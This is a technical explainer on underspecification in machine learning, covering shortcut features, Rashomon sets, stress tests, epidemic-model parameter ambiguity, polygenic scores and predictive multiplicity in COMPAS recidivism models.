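# Why models with equal validation accuracy can rely on different features: underspecification and counterfactual invariance

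## What validation accuracy shows and what it leaves open

A procedure for producing machine-learning models is underspecified when it can return many models that score about equally well on the standard test but behave differently in other respects. The standard test measures accuracy on examples that the developers kept out of training. Two image classifiers could both identify photographs of cows with 95% accuracy on such examples, even if one responds to the outline of the animal and the other to the grass it stands on. Their accuracy would differ on photographs of cows on a beach, where there is no grass.

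Statisticians knew a version of the problem before deep learning. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial forecasting, cites 1989 work in statistics and econometrics on competing models that describe the same data adequately. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues objected that developers often treat models with equal held-out scores as equivalent, although such models can behave very differently in use.

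### Predictors, pipelines and held-out data

A predictor, or model, is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a label y or a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The predictor's risk is R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where E is the average over everything the source of the data could produce. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk.

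Developers cannot compute the risk exactly because they do not have all the data, so they estimate it. They split their examples at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other, the held-out data. Validation accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the model predicts correctly. Because the split is random, the held-out examples are a fair sample from the same distribution as the training examples, and a model that has only memorised its training set will score badly on them. Validation accuracy is therefore good evidence of how often the model will be right on new inputs from the same source.

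The pipeline is the whole procedure that turns training data into a trained model, including the architecture (the form of the function), the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), the settings and the validation. In most pipelines, the weights also start at random values and the examples arrive in random order. A number called the random seed determines both, and a developer rarely has any reason to prefer one seed to another. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, also count hardware among the arbitrary choices.

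D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified if it could produce many different predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data. Underspecification is a property of the pipeline, which doesn't determine which of these predictors it will produce, although each predictor is itself fully specified. D'Amour and Heller describe this in practical terms as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

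The 2020 preprint of the paper, by D'Amour and colleagues, also defines the near-optimal set as all the predictors f that a pipeline could return with risk R(f) ≤ R_min + ε, where R_min is the lowest risk and ε is a tolerance. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) lists "Rashomon set" and "set of good models" as other names for it. Nobody can enumerate the whole set for a neural network, so researchers train the same architecture many times and keep the models that fall within the tolerance. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the result an empirical Rashomon set, because it contains only the models that the chosen training procedures reached.

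### Two features that predict equally well

Two rules can be equally accurate while relying on different features. Suppose photographs are labeled "cow" or "no cow", and each has two features, the outline of the animal (A) and the ground (B). Each feature takes one of two values, indicating "cow" or "no cow", and matches the label in 95% of photographs. One rule predicts the label using only A and the other using only B, so both are 95% accurate.

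| Case | Share of photographs | "Follow A" | "Follow B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both match the label | 0.92 | right | right |
| Only A matches | 0.03 | right | wrong |
| Only B matches | 0.03 | wrong | right |
| Neither matches | 0.02 | wrong | wrong |

Both rules are right on 0.92 + 0.03 = 0.95 of photographs. No rule that uses A and B can do better if each case contains as many cows as non-cows. The features agree on 94% of photographs. They are both right on 0.92 of all photographs and both wrong on only 0.02, so the best guess when they agree is the label they indicate. In the remaining 6% the features disagree and each is right half the time, so any guess adds 0.03 to the accuracy. Four different rules reach the maximum of 0.95: follow A, follow B, predict "cow" if either feature points to a cow, and predict "cow" only if both do.

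If we flip B in every photograph and leave A unchanged, as if pasting each animal onto the opposite background, "follow A" keeps all its predictions, while "follow B" changes every one. The "either" and "both" rules each change exactly half of theirs. All four rules have the same maximum accuracy, but their dependence on B ranges from none to complete.

The difference between the rules doesn't affect accuracy until the data change. Suppose that in a new collection the ground is chosen by coin flip, independently of the animal. "Follow A" still scores 95%, "follow B" falls to 50%, and the other two fall to 72.5%. If the outline were random instead, "follow A" would fall to 50%. The judgement that A is the proper feature comes from the person who wanted a cow detector and knows that grass is not part of a cow, not from the accuracy figures.

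*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Moons were also smaller. A network could therefore solve the task by using shape, the number of white pixels, or location. All three rules work on held-out pictures with the same layout, so accuracy on those pictures cannot show which rule a network uses. The network, which had three fully connected layers, did very well on them. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had relied on location.

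### How far the ambiguity goes

The example relies on a weakness of accuracy, which counts only whether the model's favoured label was right. Most classifiers report probabilities, and developers commonly train them on cross-entropy, a loss defined as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. Models with equal cross-entropy have much less freedom to differ than models with equal accuracy.

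*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) distinguishes proper scores from strictly proper ones. A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well. The logarithmic score, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed, is strictly proper. Accuracy, or the zero-one score, is proper but not strictly proper. If rain is 90% likely, forecasts of 60% and 90% earn the same score because both predict rain.

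The proof for cross-entropy takes one line, and *Dynamics to decision* (2026) gives it in this form. Fix an input, let η be the true probability of the label given that input, and let p be the model's probability. The expected loss is

−η log p − (1 − η) log(1 − p) = H(η) + KL(η‖p).

H(η) is the uncertainty that no model can remove. KL(η‖p), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from η and is zero only when they are equal. So each input has exactly one best prediction, the true probabilities η. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) notes that any departure from them gives strictly positive excess risk.

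In the cow example, the ideal predictor assigns probability 0.92/0.94, or about 0.979, to the label on which A and B agree, and 0.5 to each label when they disagree. Its expected cross-entropy is about 0.138. The best A-only predictor always assigns 0.95 to the label A indicates, which gives an expected cross-entropy of about 0.199, and the best B-only predictor has the same expected cross-entropy. A large held-out set would easily show the gap between the ideal predictor and these two, even though all three have the same accuracy. It would not distinguish the A-only predictor from the B-only one, because they tie on cross-entropy as well.

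Underspecification can remain even if the ideal predictor is unique, because the uniqueness argument assumes a perfect learner with unlimited data and a class of functions that contains the truth. Even under these assumptions, the predictor is unique only where inputs occur. *Dynamics to decision* states that two continuous predictors that both reach the optimum must agree throughout an open region if every part of that region has positive probability. Outside such regions, the loss does not constrain them.

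Suppose every cow in the data stands on grass and no other animal does. A predictor that uses only the animal's outline and one that uses only the ground then give identical probabilities for every photograph. Neither more data from the same source nor a better loss function would distinguish them. In the terms of *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, the two predictors show no predictive multiplicity (different predictions) on this source but complete decision-basis multiplicity (reliance on different features).

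Researchers in causal inference call the missing condition positivity, a term D'Amour and colleagues also use. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to causal methods for anthropologists, defines it for studies of an exposure, such as a medical treatment, as the requirement that each level of the exposure have some chance of occurring within every combination of background characteristics. The guide distinguishes combinations that cannot occur (people born without a uterus cannot have a hysterectomy) from those that can occur but are rare or absent in the data by chance. A cow on a beach is of the second kind, and stress tests are possible because someone could photograph one.

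Even when the test set includes inputs that would reveal which features a model relies on, they may change its accuracy too little to settle the question. An accuracy p measured on N examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), the typical error from the random choice of test examples. For 95% accuracy on 10,000 examples, this is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022, or about 0.22 percentage points. If two models are tested on separate sets of that size, the standard error of the difference is about 0.31 points, so a gap of less than about 0.6 points could easily be chance.

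Testing both models on the same examples makes small differences in accuracy easier to detect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends this paired comparison for language models because similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so much of the random variation cancels. But a paired test can still miss a real difference. Suppose the outline and the ground disagree in only one photograph in 1,000, and the outline is right in six of every ten disagreements. "Follow A" then has a true advantage of 0.02 points. A test set of 10,000 contains about ten such photographs, and the paired standard error is about 0.03 points, so the advantage would be too small to detect. Yet "follow B" would still lose about 45 points if the ground became random.

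Training loss, like validation accuracy, can fail to distinguish between models. *Same Error, Different Function* describes the loss on weakly informative data as a broad, shallow basin in which many settings of the weights do nearly equally well. The settings a run ends with then depend on other factors, including the seed and the optimiser. Teney and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Predicting Is Not Understanding* that validation performance on the training distribution cannot be used to choose a model for a different distribution without further assumptions. The same problem affects claims that one method beats another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds a term for variation between seeds to the statistics of such claims in medical imaging, which raises the evidence needed to claim superiority.

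### What repeated training can show

The ideal predictor for the cows uses the ground. When the two features agree, flipping B, the ground feature, moves its predicted probability from 0.979 to 0.5. An analyst who thinks the ground should not matter would call B a spurious feature, but a perfectly trained model relies on it here because that lowers the loss.

In a structural failure, a model relies on a spurious feature because doing so improves validation performance. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors draw around the lesions that worry them, so ink predicts cancer in the training images. A model that ignored the ink would lose useful information and would probably score worse on held-out images from the same clinics.

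Underspecification involves no such conflict, because the near-optimal set contains both models that rely on the spurious feature and models that do not. Retraining with new seeds can therefore help distinguish the two problems. If the failure is structural, every well-trained model should show it to a similar degree, whereas if the pipeline is underspecified with respect to the behaviour in question, models with nearly equal validation accuracy should differ widely in that behaviour. For example, if ten cow classifiers all lost about 30 points on beaches, that would suggest a structural failure, while losses spread between 5 and 45 points would suggest underspecification. A pipeline can have both problems, with a poor average and a wide spread around it.

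Structural failures and underspecification also need different remedies. To fix a structural failure, the developer has to change the data or the objective, and probably accept a lower validation score. When the pipeline is underspecified, the near-optimal set already contains a model with the wanted behaviour and an equally good score, so the developer has to find that model.

Twenty seeds can agree and still all rely on the wrong feature. A structural failure can produce such agreement, as when twenty skin classifiers all rely on the ink. Even without a structural failure, new seeds explore only part of the near-optimal set, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge of their own experiments. Every run shares an architecture, an optimiser and other settings, and these can lead all the runs to the same feature. In the star-and-moon task, for example, Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional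 network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, could not have taken the location shortcut. Retraining the fully connected network with new seeds would not have revealed this effect of architecture.

*Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) compares models trained on METABRIC, a collection of genetic and clinical data on breast cancer. Ten came from ordinary training runs, and three came from a search for well-performing models with interpretations as different as possible. The genes that mattered most to those three did not overlap with the genes that mattered in the ten ordinary runs. Genes often vary together, so one group can stand in for another. Anyone who had looked only at the ten runs could have concluded that any good predictor must use the genes that mattered in them.

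Reseeding establishes underspecification if results differ between seeds by more than test-set noise would produce. A narrow spread does not rule out a structural failure or a near-optimal set much larger than the part the seeds reached.

### Stress tests and counterfactual invariance

Finding out which feature a model relies on requires testing for it. A stress test is built to check a required behaviour that validation accuracy does not. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds, and the cow rules get different scores on each.

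A stratified test divides existing held-out data into groups and reports performance for each. In 5% of the photographs, the ground is misleading because a cow is off the grass or another animal is on it. "Follow B" gets all of these wrong, and "Follow A" gets 60% of them right (0.03 out of 0.05). The test needs no new data, but it does need a record of the ground in each photograph and enough photographs in the small group, which would contain about 500 out of 10,000. If the held-out data includes no such photographs, the test is impossible.

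A shifted test measures average performance on data from a distribution other than the training one. For example, in the collection where a coin flip decided the ground, "follow A" scored 95% and "follow B" scored 50%. Real shifted tests use data such as photographs from a new camera or patients from another hospital. They come close to measuring what a user cares about, but a drop in the average does not identify its cause, because a new hospital differs from the old one in many ways at once.

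A contrastive test compares a model's outputs on matched inputs that differ in one chosen respect. Flipping the ground while leaving the animal alone was a contrastive test, and it showed the clearest difference between the models: one changed none of its predictions and the other changed all of them. The test also needs no labels, because it only measures whether the output changes. A test for choosing between two particular models can be very small, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the minimal stress test for this choice.

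The requirement behind many contrastive tests has a precise form. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a variable Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Here X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. (Strictly, the equation may fail on a set of cases with probability zero.) The paper's example is a program that judges whether a restaurant review is favourable, where Z is the cuisine. Replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" should not change the verdict. "Follow A" is counterfactually invariant to the ground, but "follow B" is not.

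The equation contains no label and refers to two versions of the same input. A held-out set contains only one version of each input, the one somebody wrote or photographed, so validation accuracy cannot check counterfactual invariance. Veitch and colleagues leave the choice of Z to the analyst and show that the observable consequences of invariance depend on the causal structure of the data. A contrastive test creates the missing version by editing the input, so its reliability depends on the quality of the edit. For example, if a review calls a restaurant "Mexican" in the first line and later praises the tacos, replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" produces a review that nobody would have written about an Indian restaurant, and the model's prediction might change because of that mismatch.

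## Epidemic curves and genetic risk scores, where the ambiguity can be calculated

For a model with only two parameters, one equation can describe the whole set of near-optimal parameter values. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* gives an example, the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model of an epidemic. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an outbreak with this model and then fitted the same model to the early infection numbers. The model was therefore correct by construction, and the only task was to recover the parameters that had produced the data.

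### Why early infections fix only the growth rate

The SIR model divides a population into people who can still catch the disease (a share s), people who are infectious (a share i) and people who have recovered or died (the rest). It has two parameters. β is the number of people an infectious person infects per day while everyone else is still susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The shares change according to

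ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − i/D

and the recovered share grows by i/D per day. At the start of an outbreak almost everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the second equation becomes di/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)i. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The data determine this difference but not the two numbers in it, much as the monthly change in a bank balance doesn't determine the deposits and the withdrawals.

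Suppose infections grow exponentially at a rate of 0.2 per day, doubling about every three and a half days. Every pair of transmission rate β and infectious period D with β = 0.2 + 1/D fits that growth. These pairs differ in the reproduction number R = βD, the average number of people one infectious person infects in a fully susceptible population. Since R = 1 + 0.2D, a longer infectious period means a larger R.

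R determines how high the epidemic will go. Dividing the second equation by the first gives di/ds = −1 + 1/(Rs). Integrating from the start of the outbreak, where s is about 1 and i about 0, gives

i = 1 − s + (ln s)/R.

Infections peak when di/dt = 0, which happens at s = 1/R. Substituting this value gives a peak of 1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

| | D = 7 days | D = 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
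| β | 0.343 | 0.236 |
| R | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| Share still susceptible at the peak | 42% | 15% |
| Share infectious at the peak | 22% | 56% |

The early data would hardly help a hospital planner tell which column applies. If both epidemics start from the same number of infections, their curves differ by only about 1.5% when 1% of the population is infectious, and errors in real case counts are usually much larger. Holding out some of the early days as a validation set would not help either, because both curves fit those days too.

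### How the starting guess becomes the forecast

D'Amour and colleagues fitted the parameters by gradient descent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. They found that the answer depended on D₀, the starting value of D.

Early in the outbreak, the loss depends on the parameters only through β − 1/D. The slope of this quantity is 1 with respect to β but 1/D² with respect to D, or about 0.02 when D is 7 and 0.001 when D is 28. Plain gradient descent therefore adjusts β and barely changes D. At D = 7, for example, a correction of 0.1 to β moves D by about 0.002 days. A modeller who starts at 7 days ends near 7 days and forecasts a peak of 22%, while one who starts at 28 forecasts 56%, although both fit the data equally well. Fitting the logarithms of β and D instead would lead to a different point on the same curve of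 equally good fits, so even the choice of scale for the parameters can affect the forecast.

Estimating D from another source, such as records of how long patients stay infectious, resolves the ambiguity, because the growth rate then gives β. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020) points out that this works even if health services record only a constant fraction of infections, because a constant fraction doesn't change the growth rate. The forecast still depends on how accurate the estimate of D is. In the example, each day of error changes R by 0.2.

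The outside knowledge must also concern the right quantity. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (Weitz and Dushoff, 2014) examines the West African outbreak, where people caught the disease from the dead as well as from the living. Researchers had rough figures for the incubation period and for the time from becoming infectious to death or recovery, but R remained uncertain because nobody knew what share of infections came from bodies. A larger share implied a larger R at the same growth rate. Contact tracing suggested a share of 10% to 30%. Modellers who left out this route would tend to underestimate R and could not estimate the benefit of safer burials. Weitz and Dushoff estimated that burial teams would prevent 0.2 to 1 infections per case if they could stop all transmission from the dead.

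### Whether waiting for more data helps

Data from later in the outbreak contain more information, since the curve bends as susceptible people run out, but noise can hide much of it. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) simulated an epidemic with a true R of 3 in a population of ten million, added random errors to the daily counts and fitted the model, repeating this 1,000 times. Although the data ran until more than half the population had caught the disease, the fitted values of R ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. β − 1/D was nearly constant across the estimates.

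Real data can be just as ambiguous. Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke (2026), in *Ambiguity in identifying parameters of an SIR model*, fitted 84 days of New York City's Omicron wave, including its decline. A fit with an infectious period of 2.9 days and an R of 1.5 had an error of 6.4%, and one with an infectious period of 25.6 days and an R of 5.5 had an error of 5.9%. Both had a growth rate of about 0.17 a day. The fraction of infections that appeared in the counts was unknown, which gave the fits more freedom than in the simulated case.

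Shayak and colleagues also proved that perfect data on a whole outbreak would determine both R and D, through the ratio of the final rate of decline to the initial rate of growth. So the ambiguity comes from the data, not the model. Applying this ratio to the New York data gave them a third answer, with an R of 3.5 and an infectious period of about 10 days. The method comes too late for forecasting because it needs data from the end of the outbreak.

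*Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) finds that R and the final size of an outbreak are often poorly determined, while the height and timing of the peak become much better determined by the time the peak arrives. Planners would want estimates of the peak before then.

### A thousand genetic scores for eye pressure

In the epidemic model, one parameter can make up for a change in the other. In genetics one feature can stand in for another. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait from many genetic variants, which are places in the genome where people differ. Most scores are weighted sums,

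score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₘxₘ,

where xⱼ is the number of copies of variant j that a person carries (0, 1 or 2) and bⱼ is a weight estimated from people whose trait is known.

Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so someone who carries one variant usually carries its neighbour on the chromosome. Geneticists call this association linkage disequilibrium. It makes neighbouring variants nearly collinear, meaning their columns of data are almost identical, so analysts can't easily use regression to determine which one affects the trait. They commonly group strongly correlated variants and keep one from each group.

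D'Amour and colleagues used this choice to build 1,000 near-equivalent predictors of intraocular pressure, the fluid pressure inside the eye. Their data came from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health records from about half a million volunteers. Each score used a different selection of representatives from 129 clusters of variants. These scores are a tiny sample of the possibilities, since even two candidates per cluster would allow 2¹²⁹ different scores, or about 7 × 10³⁸.

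All 1,000 scores predicted eye pressure about equally well for British people held out of the training data. Their accuracy varied far more in a second group, which the paper labels "non-British". The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order in both groups and 0 no relation. One score, which used a standard rule for picking representatives, did slightly better than most on the British test data but no better than the others on the second group.

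A correlation of 0.135 across 1,000 scores is probably not zero, but it is of little use for choosing a score, since it would account for less than 2% of the variation in rank. The correlation is weak partly because the scores performed so similarly on British data that chance differences in the test sample can reorder them. An analyst choosing a score from British data would face the same near-ties, so the validation test would still be of little help.

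### Why a good stand-in can fail elsewhere

Suppose one variant affects eye pressure and two neighbours merely accompany it. A neighbour used in its place captures a share of its effect equal to the square of their correlation. If both neighbours have a correlation of 0.98 with it in the British data, both capture 96%, and the choice between them hardly matters. Another population has a different history of mixing and inheritance, so the correlations there might be 0.95 and 0.5. The first neighbour would then capture 90% of the effect and the second 25%. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

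Genetic studies partly support this account. *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes* (2025) compares UK Biobank participants of African and European ancestry. For 47 of 53 measured traits, variants had nearly the same effects in both groups, with an estimated correlation of 0.98. If the causal variants work alike, most of the loss in accuracy must come from something else, such as the variants that stand in for them. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (2025) attributes 82% of the accuracy lost in people of African ancestry to differences in linkage disequilibrium and in how common the variants are. The same two factors explain only 34% of the loss in East Asian ancestries and 25% in South Asian ones.

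Scores trained on one population usually do worse on others, whichever representatives the analyst picks. *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* (2023) reports that accuracy falls steadily as people's genetic distance from the training sample grows, with an average correlation of −0.95 across 84 traits. Because all the scores share this loss, it is closer to a structural failure. The eye-pressure experiment adds a second problem, the wide spread among scores that British data cannot tell apart.

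The "non-British" label covers more than ancestry, so the average loss is harder to interpret. *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* (2020) shows that accuracy can depend on age, sex and socio-economic status even among people of similar ancestry. In *Three Open Questions in Polygenic Score Portability*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that socio-economic measures explain differences in accuracy between individuals about as well as genetic distance does. These findings matter less for the spread between scores, because all 1,000 scores were tested on the same people. Any difference between two scores has to come from their variants and noise from the test sample.

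### A shift aimed at one of two equally accurate networks

D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simple neural network mathematically. A random-feature network computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x),

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each vector wⱼ picks out a random direction in the input, and training never changes it. Training fits only the output weights aⱼ. Two networks with different random directions are the equivalent of two runs with different seeds.

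When the network, the dataset and the number of input dimensions are all large, almost any draw of the random directions gives nearly the same held-out error. D'Amour and colleagues took two such networks and used the random directions of the first to construct a small shift in the test inputs that would increase that network's error as much as possible. The shift roughly tripled the first network's error and barely affected the second's.

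Roughly speaking, each network is most vulnerable to shifts of its inputs in a direction that depends on its own random weights. In a high-dimensional space, two random directions are almost at right angles (in 100 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.1), so moving the inputs along one hardly moves them along the other. Someone who knew the second network's weights could construct a shift that harmed it and spared the first, so the second network isn't more robust in general.

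The existence result is relevant to deep networks because some very wide ones learn while their weights stay close to their random starting values, a regime called lazy training. These networks behave much like models with fixed random features. The analysis therefore gives good reason to expect that they can have equal held-out error but different weaknesses, and that differences in the random starting values alone can produce those different weaknesses.

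The threefold increase does not carry over in the same way. Most practical deep networks change their internal features during training, and two runs may end up with similar ones. More importantly, the shift in this analysis is adversarial, chosen by someone who knows one network's weights and looks for the worst direction. A new camera or hospital changes the data independently of any network's weights, so the shift might hurt both networks equally or neither. The theorem does not estimate how often ordinary changes make equally accurate models perform differently. Researchers have to measure that by retraining real networks and testing them.

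## Recidivism prediction and the full range of feature use among equally accurate models

Retraining produces only some of the models in the near-optimal set. But for some simple kinds of model, an analyst can calculate the least and the most that any model in the set relies on a feature, without fitting every model. Much of this work concerns recidivism prediction, which estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again.

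Breiman used the Rashomon effect to warn about explanations. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) recounts that he asked how anyone could tell which explanation was correct if several models fitted the data and each gave a different one. An analyst who lists the important features of one model has learned about that model, and perhaps little about what produced the data. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, therefore report a feature's importance as a range over all the good models.

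### Model reliance and its range

To measure how much a model relies on a feature, Fisher and colleagues swap the feature's values between people. Each person keeps their outcome and their other features but receives someone else's value of the chosen feature, which then carries no information about the outcome. The model reliance of f is

MR(f) = (expected loss after swapping) / (original expected loss).

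A model reliance (MR) of 1 means the swap does not change the loss, and an MR of 2 means it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the interval from the lowest to the highest MR among the near-optimal models in a chosen class, such as all linear models.

Suppose 100 defendants have two yes/no features, a prior record and being under 25. (These figures are invented.)

| Group | Defendants | Rearrested |
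|---|---|---|
| Record, under 25 | 35 | 25 |
| Record, 25 or over | 15 | 8 |
| No record, under 25 | 15 | 7 |
| No record, 25 or over | 35 | 10 |

Sixteen rules are possible with two such features. Four of them make between 34 and 36 errors, and the other twelve make at least 49.

| Predict rearrest for | Errors | Errors after swapping records | Reliance on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| anyone with a record | 34 | 50 | 1.47 |
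| anyone with a record or under 25 | 35 | 43 | 1.23 |
| anyone with a record and under 25 | 35 | 43 | 1.23 |
| anyone under 25 | 36 | 36 | 1.00 |

Whether every near-optimal rule uses the record depends on the tolerance the analyst chose. With a tolerance of two extra errors, all four rules are near-optimal and the interval is 1.00 to 1.47, so a near-optimal rule can ignore the record. With a tolerance of one, the last rule no longer qualifies, the interval narrows to 1.23 to 1.47, and every near-optimal rule uses the record.

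Richer classes contain too many models to list, so Fisher and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the two losses. In the example, no rule brings (errors after swapping) + 7 × (original errors) below 288. Any rule with at most 35 original errors must therefore make at least 288 − 7 × 35 = 43 errors after swapping, so its reliance is at least 43/35, or about 1.23. A single minimisation thus bounds the reliance of every near-optimal rule, and searching over the weight (7 here) gives the tightest bound. The method works for linear models and some flexible extensions of them. For neural networks, finding the true minimum cannot be guaranteed, and Fisher and colleagues call the calculation an open problem.

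### The COMPAS score in Broward County

COMPAS is a commercial risk score whose developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret. The news organisation ProPublica studied the scores and criminal records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It fitted a linear model of the score, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) argues that one model is not enough to support this conclusion, since others might explain the scores equally well without using race.

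Fisher and colleagues tested how far such models could differ. They used 3,373 defendants whom the records list as African-American or Caucasian. Their models predicted each person's COMPAS score for violent recidivism, rather than actual rearrests, because the aim was to learn about the score. The model class was a form of kernel regression, which predicts from a person's similarity to 500 reference defendants and can fit curves that a linear model would miss. A model was near-optimal if its squared error exceeded that of a reference model by no more than about 10%. The other 2,873 defendants supplied the data for these results:

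| Features swapped together | Reliance of the reference model | Range over near-optimal models | 95% confidence interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, number of priors, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

The lower end of the first range, 1.00, means that some near-optimal model in the class predicts COMPAS scores without relying on race or sex. COMPAS may still rely on them, since it could lie anywhere in the range. The upper end is more informative because it implies that race and sex are probably not the main influences on the score if COMPAS lies in the range, although the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. But COMPAS lies in the range only if the class contains a near-optimal model that relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. Fisher and colleagues state this as an assumption, which is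 hard to check because the formula is secret.

The results also depend on which features are classed as acceptable. COMPAS does not use race explicitly, so the concern is about proxies, which are features that carry information about race. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that prior convictions can be a proxy, because arrest rates differ between groups, especially for misdemeanours and drug offences, but they still class the number of priors as acceptable. A score could therefore have a reliance of 1.00 on race and still rate Black defendants as riskier because of their records.

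When the outcome is actual rearrest within two years, race and prior record can partly replace each other. *Variable Importance Clouds* examines logistic regressions and decision trees for 7,214 Broward defendants. Both classes contain good models that do not rely on race, and race tends to be important only in models where prior record is not. Separate intervals for the two features would hide this trade-off, and an average would hide even more. In *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* (2021), the average importance of race across 350 near-optimal logistic models was not clearly above zero, but some of those models could still rely on it.

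The range can also change with the class of models. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) compares near-optimal decision trees for the COMPAS data with a near-optimal set drawn from several classes, including neural networks. Most of the trees gave one feature based on prior offences either almost no importance or almost the highest importance of any feature. In the mixed set, most models gave it between 25% and 60% of the importance of their top feature. A range from one class is therefore only partial evidence about what good models in general must use.

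Decision trees are one of the few model classes for which a computer can list every near-optimal model. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) does this without first splitting continuous features such as age into yes/no bands. Their approximate method in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) finds almost all of these trees with far less time and memory.

### People whose prediction depends on the choice of model

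A defendant may care less about a model's overall use of features than about whether an equally good model would have given them a different prediction. Marx and colleagues call such conflicts predictive multiplicity and measure them in two ways. Let h₀ be the baseline classifier, let h range over the near-optimal classifiers, and let 1[…] be 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For n people,

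ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max_h 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max_h (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one near-optimal model would change. Discrepancy is the largest share that any single near-optimal model would change. In the invented example, the record rule is the baseline, and a near-optimal model can make at most one more error than it does. The "or" rule changes the prediction for the 15 younger people without a record, and the "and" rule changes it for the 15 older people with one. Ambiguity is therefore 30% and discrepancy is 15%.

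Marx and colleagues calculated ambiguity and discrepancy for linear classifiers on a COMPAS dataset of 5,380 people. For each person in the training set, they searched for the most accurate linear classifier that gave that person the opposite prediction, then checked whether its error was within the tolerance. Among models within one percentage point of the best training error, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across eight recidivism datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In COMPAS data on violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for Caucasians.

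Held-out data would hardly settle the choice between the models. The model with the greatest discrepancy from the baseline had a test error of 34.5%, against the baseline's 33.4%, and the two disagreed on 15.1% of a test set of about 1,080 people. The standard error of the paired difference is then about 1.2 points, so the 1.1-point gap could easily be due to chance. The baseline gives almost no weight to whether the charge was a misdemeanour, while the other model weights it about as heavily as sex or being under 25.

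Marx and colleagues also tried the sampling approach. They fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties on large weights and compared the good ones. This gave an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, far below the true 44% and 17%.

High accuracy limits how much two models can disagree. Two yes-or-no classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so discrepancy cannot exceed the tolerance plus twice the baseline error. For a classifier with 1% error and a tolerance of one point, the ceiling is 3%. Recidivism models are wrong about a third of the time, so their ceiling is at least about two thirds, too high to rule out substantial disagreement.

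A second criterion may also leave many models to choose from. When Marx and colleagues compared the near-optimal COMPAS models on how equal their accuracy was across ethnic groups, 102 models came within 1% of the best. They recommend reporting ambiguity and discrepancy alongside test error. Developers could then give the favourable prediction to people on whom the models conflict, or decide not to use a model at all.

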